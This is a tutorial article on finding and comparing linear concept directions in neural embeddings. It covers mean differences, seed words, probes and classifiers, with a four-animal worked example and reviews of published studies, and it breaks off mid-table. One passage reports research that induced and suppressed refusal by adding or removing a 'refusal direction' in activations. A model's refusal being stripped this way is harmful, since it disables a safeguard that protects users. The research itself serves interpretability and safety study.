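# Fitting and comparing linear concept directions in neural embedding spaces

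## What is a concept direction, and what is it used for?

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's embedding space along which a named property, such as size, gender, sentiment or truth, varies or appears to vary. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network produces to represent a word, sentence or image. (Researchers more often call a list from an intermediate layer of a running model an activation.) A typical embedding has several hundred to several thousand numbers. People can seldom interpret any single number, but a weighted combination of them often tracks a recognisable property.

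Two families of methods find concept directions. One subtracts the average embedding of examples without a property from the average embedding of examples with it. The other trains a regression model or classifier, known as a probe, to predict the property, and uses the probe's weights as the direction. The two approaches often produce different vectors from the same data, and how much that matters depends on what the direction is used for.

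### Four animals in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding gives each animal just two numbers, with made-up values:

| Animal | Embedding x | Group | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (0, 1) | small | 0.8 |
| cat | (2, 1) | small | 2.0 |
| horse | (4, 3) | large | 4.8 |
| elephant | (4, 7) | large | 8.0 |

We can get a direction for size by averaging each group coordinate by coordinate and subtracting the small animals' mean from the large animals' mean. The mean of the small animals is (1, 1) and the mean of the large ones is (4, 5), so the difference is (3, 4). The typical large animal is therefore 3 further along the first coordinate than the typical small one, and 4 further along the second.

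The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the cat, u·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. This is the cat's projection score, the position of its embedding along the line that u defines. The scores in the last column of the table rank all four animals in the right order. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

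Cosine similarity compares two directions without regard to length. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). A size direction built from the mouse and the horse alone would be (4, 2). Its cosine similarity with (3, 4) is 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees.

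Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as the average squared deviation from their mean. The four projection scores have mean 3.9 and variance 7.71. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. A covariance matrix has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. It is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all examples x, where μ is the overall mean and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Across the four animals, the two coordinates have covariance 3. If we instead measure each animal's deviation from its own group's mean, the covariance is 0, so the coordinates rise together here only because large animals have high values on both.

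| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | embedding of one input | (2, 1) for the cat |
| y | label (1 with the property, 0 without) or graded score | 1 for the horse |
| n, p | number of examples, number of dimensions | 4, 2 |
| μ₊, μ₋ | mean embedding with and without the property | (4, 5), (1, 1) |
| Δ | mean difference, μ₊ − μ₋ | (3, 4) |
| Σ | covariance matrix of all embeddings | variances 2.75 and 6, covariance 3 |
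| W | within-group covariance matrix | variances 0.5 and 2, covariance 0 |
| w | weights that a regression or classifier fits, giving the prediction w·x + b | depends on the method |

### From word analogies to language models

Concept directions became popular with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". They used this arithmetic to correctly answer almost 40% of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms (such as "good is to better as rough is to what?"), where guessing would get a small fraction of 1% right. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, extracted a gender direction from ten word pairs such as she/he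 and daughter/son, and showed that the positions of occupations along it largely match stereotypes. Psychologists and social scientists then used the method to build scales. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, placed animals on a line from "small" to "big", using a few seed words for each end, and did the same for danger, cost, speed and a dozen other properties. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, describe similar work in sociology by Kozlowski and colleagues (2019), who ordered sports and music genres along dimensions of affluence, gender, race and morality.

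In image networks, much the same object is called a concept activation vector. It is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that do not. In language models, a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it, so the method can also be applied to properties of whole statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took activations from the LLaMA-2 models for simple sentences about cities, translations and numbers, and found that the activations for true and false sentences separate linearly. Researchers have since reported directions for other properties, including sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, sycophancy and the refusal of requests.

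### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised that wording in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

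The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and it is false. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats and a single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Several models place the numbers in addition problems on a spiral. The weak form covers only some features. It has plenty of support, but it is hard to see what could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

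Instead of the general question, Lee and colleagues prefer to ask whether a particular feature is linear in a particular model, at a particular layer, on particular inputs. That seems better, because the answers vary. In two language models, the link from a country to its capital is linear, but the link from a company to its chief executive, which appears less often in training text, is not. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the formal treatment to concepts that have no opposite in the way "female" has "male", such as being an animal.

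In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three things "linearly represented" can mean, even for one feature at one layer. Keeping these senses separate makes most disputes about concept directions easier to follow.

A claim about prediction means that, for some weights w and constant b, w·x + b predicts the property of new inputs with acceptable accuracy. That accuracy can depend heavily on how one defines the property. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small language model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Probes that distinguished black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

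Under a displacement claim, changing the property and nothing else moves the embedding along one particular vector. Successful prediction does not guarantee this. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about image models, where linear classifiers succeed widely. In the four-animal example, a straight line separates large from small without error, but the steps from mouse to horse, (4, 2), and from cat to elephant, (2, 6), are 45 degrees apart. These steps are not clean tests, because a horse differs from a mouse in more than size. Word analogies are direct evidence for displacement, but the evidence is mixed. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

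A network uses a concept direction if its later layers depend on an embedding's position along that direction when they compute the output. Predictive accuracy can't establish this, because an embedding may contain information that the later layers don't use. Testing it requires changing the embedding and observing the effect on the output.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explicitly states one condition that is sufficient for the three claims to agree on a single vector. The condition is a strong assumption: each embedding is a sum of concept directions, and directions for different concepts hardly interfere with one another. If it holds, the weights of a well-trained classifier line up with the direction along which the concept moves.

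A more basic difficulty, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, is that a displacement and a set of classifier weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as p numbers. In the animal example, suppose we halve the second coordinate of every embedding and double the next layer's weights on that coordinate. The network still computes exactly what it did before. The mean difference becomes (3, 2), but the weights that reproduce the old projection scores become (0.6, 1.6) to compensate for the halving. The cosine between the two vectors therefore falls from 1 to 0.81.

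Park and colleagues show that language models have this freedom. A language model scores each candidate for the next word by taking the dot product of the context's embedding with that word's output vector. Transforming the output vectors by any invertible matrix and applying the compensating change to the embeddings leaves every prediction the same. Training therefore does not determine what the angles between vectors should be, and there is no obvious reason to treat the ordinary dot product as the meaningful one. They instead choose an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles) that makes the vectors for independently variable concepts, such as French versus English and male versus female, perpendicular. They estimate it from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Under this inner product, the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes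 it are the same.

The theory covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues observe that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where no such result is available. They also note that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Scoring, describing and changing

People want concept directions for three purposes, and each comes with its own standard of success.

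Scoring uses a direction to measure how dangerous, formal or truthful new inputs are by projecting them onto it. The direction is judged only by how well its scores agree with labels or human ratings on inputs that weren't used to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.51 between occupations' positions on the she–he line and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped they are. Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category with a property and found a median correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. A single rater's scores typically correlated at 0.76 with the average of the others, so the projections recovered a fair part of what people agree on. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities, which the line from "cheap" to "expensive" words failed to measure. Disagreement among the raters explains little of that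 range.

When researchers use a concept direction to describe how a network represents a concept, the vector itself is the finding. Description requires the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes, sometimes called the concept's pattern, rather than the direction that best predicts the concept, sometimes called its filter. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences within their ten gender pairs and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them, far more than it would for random vectors. This justifies speaking of *the* gender direction in that embedding. Marks and Tegmark plotted statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" together. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. Checking accuracy only within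 each kind of statement would not have revealed this difference.

Concept directions can be used to edit embeddings and so change a model's output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. For example, adding 5u = (3, 4) to the cat's embedding moves it to (5, 5) and raises its size score to 7.0. Subtracting the component along u instead moves the cat to (0.8, −0.6) and reduces its score to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to gender-neutral words so that words like "nurse" would score zero on gender. Erasure goes further and aims to remove everything about the concept that a linear predictor could recover. The test for all these edits is whether the output changes as intended and other things stay the same. This may be the only test that matters to someone trying to make a model safer, but it may not matter to a linguist studying how English speakers think of alligators.

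A single vector often serves several of these purposes. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Yao and colleagues examine, computed the difference between the mean activations for requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. To induce refusal, they added this vector at its full length. To suppress refusal, they scaled it to length 1 and removed the activations' component along it. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues presented both as evidence for one refusal direction, although the first edit depends on the vector's length and the second depends only on the line along which it lies.

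## How is a direction built from contrasting examples?

The most common method, the mean difference, averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the result by its length, as in the four-animal example. Researchers must first choose which inputs to contrast and where in the network to read their embeddings. These two choices fully determine the vector, and changing them can change it greatly.

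### Seed words

Word vectors come from a lookup table with one embedding per word, so the only real decision is which words to use. To build a danger scale, Grand and colleagues took "safe", "harmless" and "calm" as seed words for one end and "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" for the other. They subtracted every safe word from every dangerous word, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 difference vectors, and averaged the nine. (Erk and Apidianaki list the safe words as the positive end. This gives the same line with its sign reversed, so higher scores mean safer.)

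Averaging nine differences may sound more robust than subtracting two group means, but the result is identical. Each dangerous word dᵢ and each safe word sⱼ appears in three of the nine differences, so

(1/9) Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − sⱼ) = (1/3) Σᵢ dᵢ − (1/3) Σⱼ sⱼ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The same holds for one-to-one pairs. In the earlier example with four animals, the steps from mouse to horse, (4, 2), and from cat to elephant, (2, 6), average to (3, 4). If we pair mouse with elephant and cat with horse instead, the steps are (4, 6) and (2, 2), which also average to (3, 4). The result changes only if some words appear in more pairs than others, or if we scale each step to length 1 before averaging.

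Using several seeds per end helps because the difference between any two words reflects much besides the property. Grand and colleagues compared each of the nine lines with the average of the other eight and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.53, an angle of about 57 degrees. This overstates the agreement because each line shares a word with four of the others, so even six mutually perpendicular word vectors would produce 0.43 on the same measure. The mean cosine between a line for one property and the average line for another was 0.095, so lines for the same property do share some information about it.

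### How well seed-word scales match human ratings

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the 2018 study, tested such scales on nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories had 50 items. The 17 properties ranged from size and danger to religiosity and political leaning. Many pairings of category and property make no sense (sports differ in danger but not in size), so the researchers selected 56 using their own judgement and a survey of 50 people. For each pairing, 25 people rated every item on a slider whose ends were labelled with the seed words that defined the direction. The researchers dropped four pairings because raters hardly agreed with one another.

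The correlations varied widely across the 52 remaining combinations, with a median of 0.47 and the middle half between 0.21 and 0.65. In the median combination, the projection scores put 65% of item pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the ratings can't explain much of the shortfall, because the raters' averages were very reliable (0.94, where 1 is perfect), even though individual raters were noisy. After correcting for the remaining noise, Grand and colleagues estimate that the typical projection captured 27% of the explainable variance in the ratings.

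Extreme items such as whales and mice account for part of the success. Among the 32 combinations with statistically significant results, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the researchers removed the ten most extreme items. The reliability of the ratings also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, and the two declines did not differ significantly.

The danger and gender directions worked in every category where the researchers tried them, but the intelligence direction worked only in some. Besides the cost of cities, the clearest failure was ordering professions by whether they take place indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Erk and Apidianaki later reused the ratings and found that seed directions ordered sports by speed and animals by intelligence no better than chance. Among 13 animals, their size direction ranked the ant third largest, just below the whale and the mammoth. It also put the mammoth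 much too high, perhaps because "mammoth" is an adjective for anything huge. Erk and Apidianaki corrected many such errors by combining the seeds with human ratings.

### Choosing and checking seeds

Researchers usually pick seeds by intuition or copy them from earlier papers. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text, and found that some sets include words that already carry the association being measured. One set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees an association between women and domestic work. A set for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

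The choice of seed words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno showed this with a hypothetical study of whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography do. They trained separate word vectors on each kind of review and measured the similarity between female words and unpleasant words, using six published sets of female seeds. One set consisted mostly of words like "woman" and "she", another contained "nun" and "heroine", and a third contained occupations such as "nanny". The six sets gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography, so a scholar could find a large difference between the genres or none, depending on the set. Earlier work that they review also found that names and pronouns can give different "gender" directions, some of which track age instead.

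Their coherence measure checks whether a direction pulls its two seed sets apart:

1. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the direction.
2. Compute the mean rank of each seed set.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two mean ranks, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In word vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, a set of female family words ("sister", "aunt") paired with a set of male ones ("brother", "uncle") scored 0.91. A pair with rarer words, such as "countrywoman" and "sororal" against "countryman" and "fraternal", scored 0.38. Two lists of surnames meant to distinguish Black from white Americans scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson".

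A low coherence score is a good reason to discard a seed set, but a high score is only weak evidence that the set is meaningful. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial seed sets, each from a random word and its nearest neighbours. One pair scored almost exactly 1, even though one set included "mile" and "yards" and the other included "example" and "shorthand", which are not opposite ends of any sensible scale.

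Testing a direction on the words that built it is also partly circular. The positive group's mean always projects higher onto Δ than the negative group's, because Δ·μ₊ − Δ·μ₋ = ‖Δ‖², which is positive whenever the two means differ. The effect is large when there are few seeds. With three seeds per end and all six vectors mutually perpendicular, every seed would fall on the correct side, with a cosine of 0.41 in absolute value, only because it was used to build the direction.

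As Erk and Apidianaki summarise, Lucy and colleagues (2022) avoid this with a leave-one-out test. They remove one seed, build the direction from the rest, and check whether the removed seed falls nearer the correct end, repeating this for every seed. If six seed vectors were perpendicular to one another, the removed one would have a cosine of zero with the direction, so seeds can pass only if they share something. The seeds for danger could still pass because they are all unpleasant, so passing shows that the seeds are consistent but not that the direction represents danger.

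### Contrasting prompts and statements

In a language model, the contrasting inputs are usually whole texts, such as true and false statements ("Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan") or requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The model splits each text into tokens (words or word fragments) and computes an embedding for every token at every layer. A model with 32 layers produces 330 embeddings for a ten-token text, counting the input layer, so researchers have to choose which ones to average.

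*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual choices of token position. One is the last token, which is the only position with access to the entire text because the model reads from left to right. The other is the average over all tokens of the response. Researchers typically build one direction per layer and keep the one that best separates a set of validation examples. These need to be different from the test examples, since picking the best of 33 layers on the test set would inflate the result.

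Another choice is how to word the prompt around the text. A neutral prompt contains only the text to be scored. A concept prompt adds an instruction to consider how much of the property is present. A function prompt instructs the model to produce the property or its opposite, for example to write a correct or an incorrect program. Because a function prompt reveals the label, it can be used to build a direction but not to test one.

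Pairing texts, as with the two sentences about Paris, helps even though it doesn't change the formula. Suppose that each embedding is x = ya + t, where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a is the displacement due to truth, and t is everything else, including topic, length and wording. Then

Δ = a + (t̄₊ − t̄₋),

where t̄₊ and t̄₋ are the averages of t in the two groups. If every true statement about Paris has a false partner about Paris, the topic contributes equally to both averages and cancels. If the true statements are more often about France, some "Frenchness" remains in the direction. Large random samples also cancel accidental differences, but they do nothing about systematic ones. Once the two groups are balanced, it no longer matters which text was the partner of which.

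### Random examples as the negative group

Some properties, such as being about football, have no natural opposite. For these, the negative group can be a random sample of inputs. If a share π of all inputs has the property, the mean of a large random sample is close to πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋, and subtracting it from μ₊ gives (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋). This vector is shorter than the one we would get by comparing with all inputs that lack the property, but it has the same direction, so a few football texts in the random group do little harm.

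When a concept has an opposite, examples of that opposite make a better contrast than random inputs. "Dangerous" and "safe" are both adjectives about risk, so subtracting their embeddings cancels these shared features. Most random words are neither adjectives nor about risk, so a direction from random words to dangerous ones would include both features, and "safe" itself might well get a fairly high danger score.

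Grand and colleagues ran a more extreme version of this test, in which they subtracted nothing and projected items onto the average of the seeds for one end, such as "large", "big" and "huge". The median correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.47 to 0.06. Even choosing the better end for each combination gave worse results than using both ends.

### The first principal component of the differences

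The main alternative to averaging the pair differences is to take their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method for gender. As Antoniak and Mimno explain, it subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both words, which leaves two half-differences pointing in opposite directions. The resulting vectors therefore average to zero, and the first component is the line that fits them best.

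A line can point either way, so its sign is arbitrary. Researchers have to choose the sign using labelled examples, for instance by picking the one that gives most examples with the property a higher score than those without it. They don't need this step when they use the mean difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a version that first subtracts the mean from the pair differences. This step is risky if all the differences run from "without" to "with", because their mean is then exactly Δ, and the step removes this mean difference before the search begins. Only the variation among the differences remains. The step is harmless if about half of the differences run the other way, because the mean is then close to zero.

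Unlike the mean difference, a principal component depends on who is paired with whom. The four animals show both effects:

| Construction | Pairs | Direction | Angle from mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | either pairing | (0.60, 0.80) | 0° |
| First component, both directions | mouse–horse, cat–elephant | (0.53, 0.85) | 5° |
| First component, both directions | mouse–elephant, cat–horse | (0.58, 0.82) | 2° |
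| First component, mean removed | mouse–horse, cat–elephant | (−0.45, 0.89) | 63° |
| First component, mean removed | mouse–elephant, cat–horse | (0.45, 0.89) | 10° |

The direction in the fourth row gives the mouse and the horse the same size score.

Antoniak and Mimno found a similar dependence in real word vectors. With the original gender pairs, such as "he" and "she", one component clearly dominated. When they shuffled the partners, no component dominated, and the words at the two ends of the top component were less clearly male and female. But for social class, shuffling pairs like "richest" and "poorest" produced a component that explained more of the variance than the original pairs did. Explaining a large share of the variance is therefore weak evidence that a component represents the intended property.

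If length or formatting varies more among the pairs than the property does, the first component may follow that variation and miss the property entirely. The mean difference includes the property but mixes it with everything else that differs systematically between the groups.

### A comparison on code correctness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested both constructions on whether a program meets its task's requirements. They used four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, HumanEval (164 short Python problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that call external libraries). Each pair consisted of the benchmark's correct solution and a model-written attempt that failed the tests. They used some tasks to build the direction, others to choose the layer, and the rest for testing. The direction succeeded on a test task if it gave the highest score to the one correct program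 among four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They tested 576 configurations, varying the construction, token position, prompts, source of the pairs, benchmark and model.

The mean difference generally beat the first principal component on both benchmarks, and no other choice in building the direction had a consistently best option. The advantage was modest, with the construction method accounting for 14% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench and 3% on HumanEval.

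Token position mattered more on both benchmarks, but the better position differed between them. With neutral prompts and the mean difference, averaging over the response gave 71–77% accuracy across the four models on BigCodeBench, against 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was more accurate, at 65–75% against 50–64%. The prompts used to build and test a direction also need to match. On BigCodeBench, mean-difference directions built with concept prompts and read at the last token scored 63–69% when tested with concept prompts and 37–55% when tested with neutral ones.

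The source of the pairs could matter more than all of this. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with pairs from another collection of Python problems, and 22%, no better than guessing, with pairs from model-written tasks. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 50% to 43% and 42%.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to improve the pairs, because a correct solution and an independent failed attempt also differ in things like algorithm, structure and variable names. They made each incorrect program by introducing one small fault into the correct one, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept only the altered programs that failed the tests. By the usual argument for pairing, this should have given a cleaner direction.

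The new pairs gave worse directions for the original task of picking the correct program from the benchmark's own candidates. Compared with directions from the original pairs, accuracy fell from 57% to 20% on BigCodeBench, but only from 53% to 48% on HumanEval. The new mean-difference directions did separate unseen pairs of the same kind well, with 83% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 72% on HumanEval. Using the principal component instead of the mean difference barely changed these results. Adding versions of the faulty programs rewritten with different names and structure also had little effect.

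Part of the problem on BigCodeBench was the choice of layer, since choosing it on the benchmark's own candidates raised accuracy from 20% to 33%. Even at the best possible layer, the single-fault directions reached only 37%, compared with 62% for the original ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the difference between spotting a small fault in an otherwise correct program and judging an independent attempt. The injected faults may also differ from the mistakes models make. The pairs need to differ in the same way as the inputs to be scored, while holding other properties constant.

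## How is a direction fitted to labels or graded scores?

A mean difference only uses labels that sort examples into groups. A probe can also use graded scores, such as danger ratings from 1 to 5. It fits a prediction w·x + b, where x is the embedding, and the weight vector w is the direction. The main weakness of probes is that a regression can fit any scores perfectly, even random ones, when embeddings have more dimensions than there are examples, as they often do.

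### Least squares

The standard method for graded scores is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)².

Write x̄ and ȳ for the average embedding and the average score, and let c be the average of (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄). The entries of c are the covariances of each coordinate with the score. If the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the solution is

w = Σ⁻¹c, b = ȳ − w·x̄.

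The vector c describes how each coordinate changes with the score on its own. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for correlations between coordinates, so that information shared by two coordinates isn't counted twice.

Suppose people rate the sizes of the mouse, cat, horse and elephant from the earlier example at 1, 2, 4 and 5. Then c = (2.5, 3.5), and the solution is w = (0.60, 0.28) with b = 0.65. The predicted ratings are 0.93, 2.13, 3.90 and 5.03. Dividing w by its length gives the direction (0.90, 0.43), which is 28 degrees from the mean difference. The constant b shifts every prediction equally, so it does not affect the direction.

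### Three classifiers

When the data are labels, researchers usually train a classifier. The label ỹ is 1 for an example with the property and −1 for one without it.

Logistic regression converts w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), and finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. No formula gives the solution, so a computer approaches it in small steps.

A linear support vector machine places the boundary so that the gap between the groups is as wide as possible. A constant C sets the penalty for examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Examples well outside the gap on the correct side don't affect the boundary. Among the four animals, only the cat and the horse affect it, and the direction runs from one to the other.

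Fisher's discriminant is the direction along which the group means are furthest apart relative to the spread within the groups. It equals W⁻¹Δ, up to length. With two groups, least squares on labels of 0 and 1 always gives the same direction.

| Method | Objective | Direction for the four animals | Angle from mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, graded scores | minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² | (0.90, 0.43) | 28° |
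| Least squares, labels 0 and 1 | the same | (0.95, 0.32) | 35° |
| Fisher's discriminant | maximise (w·Δ)² / (wᵀWw) | (0.95, 0.32) | 35° |
| Support vector machine, C = 1 | minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − ỹᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) | (0.71, 0.71) | 8° |
| Logistic regression | minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−ỹᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) | no finite solution | – |

All of these directions rank the four animals correctly, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them.

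Logistic regression has no finite solution here because a straight line separates the large animals from the small ones. Once w and b put every example on the correct side, doubling both makes every predicted probability more extreme and lowers the loss further. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that this is a practical problem for language models, whose activations are often nearly separable. The direction of w can still converge while its length grows. For the four animals it approaches the support vector machine's direction, but a solver that stops early will return a different one. Adding a penalty on the length of w, as Gao and colleagues do, restores a finite solution.

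### Turning a classifier into a concept vector

In the simplest case, the concept direction is w/‖w‖, which points towards the examples with the property. For a classifier trained on a network's activations, this direction is the concept activation vector from the first section. The name comes from TCAV, a method for image networks that measures how much a small shift in the activations along the vector for a concept, such as stripes, changes the score for a class, such as "zebra".

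Many researchers standardise the embeddings before training, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised coordinates. To get a direction in the original space, Gao and colleagues divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and then scale the vector to length 1. Skipping the division would rotate the Fisher direction for the four animals by 8 degrees. The error could be much larger in a real embedding space, where some coordinates vary far more than others.

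Yes-or-no labels contain no information about degree. A probe trained to separate dangerous animals from safe ones learns which features make danger easy to recognise, and a wolf may be easier to recognise as dangerous than a hippopotamus without being more dangerous. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that researchers commonly use logistic regression or ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares, and interpret a probe's prediction as how strongly a layer represents the concept. For a probe trained on yes-or-no labels, that interpretation needs to be checked against graded scores.

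Fitted directions predict labels better than the mean difference does. Gao and colleagues compared the two on six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using six datasets that included sentiment, hate speech, sarcasm and true or false statements about cities. At the layer that did best on validation data, their penalised logistic regression averaged 86.6% accuracy on new examples, compared with 82.7% for the mean difference. The gap was about 6 points for hate speech and sarcasm but half a point for the statements about cities. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, since the mean-difference classifier simply used the midpoint between the group means.

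### More dimensions than examples

Fitting a direction means solving for p weights and one constant. Each example gives one equation, w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, there are usually infinitely many exact solutions.

Suppose we have ratings only for the cat, 2, and the horse, 4. Their embeddings, (2, 1) and (4, 3), differ by (2, 2), so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit both ratings perfectly if we choose b to match. The weights (1, 0) predict a size of 4 for the elephant, (0.5, 0.5) predict 6, (0, 1) predict 8, and (3, −2) predict −4, which is below the cat's 2. If we swap the ratings, so that the cat is rated larger than the horse, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = −1 also fit perfectly.

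The same happens with any number of examples up to p + 1, provided no embedding is redundant given the others. A linear classifier can also reproduce any labelling of them without error. With 40 rated words and 300-dimensional embeddings, there are 40 equations for 301 unknowns, so the exact solutions form a space of 261 dimensions. In such cases, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the property has a direction in the embedding space. Only predictions for new inputs can provide that evidence, and they depend on which exact solution the fitting procedure returns.

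Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used least squares to fit directions to graded personality scores. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave every character a score on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Frising and Balcells then put the explanations into prompts, recorded the model's activations as it answered ten questions, and regressed the trait scores on the activations, separately for each trait and layer.

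Before fitting, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on the trait. They report that this stabilised the regression and gave the same directions across different prompts. Averaging also left at most 41 data points per trait, because each trait has ten items with five possible answers. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so an exact fit was almost guaranteed.

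A test on adjectives that the regression had not used provides better evidence. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high scores on each trait from those associated with low scores, most clearly in the middle to late layers. The same model produced both the scores and the activations, so this shows that its associations with personality are consistent, but not that they match human judgements of the characters.

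Large collections of word ratings largely avoid the problem, because they have so many more words than predictors that chance can explain very little of the fit. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses GloVe vectors and ratings of almost 14,000 English words on scales from 1 to 9. A regression with 18 predictors for valence (how pleasant a word is) produced a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, and one with 80 predictors for arousal (how exciting a word is) produced a correlation of 0.58. The correlation for dominance was 0.67.

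Another safeguard is to test the same procedure on meaningless scores. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) applies ridge regression to Chinese word vectors to predict ratings on 11 sensorimotor dimensions for 2,859 words. To judge whether the predictions beat chance, the researchers shuffled the ratings among the words 1,000 times and compared the real result with the results from the shuffled ratings.

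### Combining ratings with seed words

Most projects have dozens of ratings rather than thousands. Erk and Apidianaki asked whether such a small set could improve a seed-word direction. They compared five models:

- SEED is the mean difference between the seed words for the two ends of the scale.
- FIT uses only human ratings. Its direction f minimises J_f = Σᵢ (f·xᵢ − k yᵢ − b)², where k and b are constants that it also fits.
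- FIT+SW adds the seed words to the rated words, giving them made-up ratings slightly beyond the highest and lowest real ones.
- FIT+SD keeps the direction close to the seed direction d by minimising αJ_f + (1 − α)(1 − cos(d, f)), where α sets the balance between ratings and seeds.
- FIT+S uses the seeds in both ways.

They tested the models on Grand and colleagues' ratings, using six combinations of category and property for tuning and 50 for evaluation. For each combination, they trained on four fifths of the words (usually about 40) and tested on the rest, rotating until each fifth had served as the test set, and repeated this process three times. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and embeddings from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. For the language models, they averaged each word's embeddings over up to ten sentences.

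One reported measure, extended rank accuracy, is the share of word pairs that the model orders the same way as the raters. Each pair contains either two test words or one test word and one training word. The other measure, squared error, is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, after rescaling the ratings to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Model | Rank accuracy, GloVe | Rank accuracy, BERT | Squared error, GloVe |
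|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.64 | 0.64 | over 1,000 |
| FIT | 0.54 | 0.51 | 113 |
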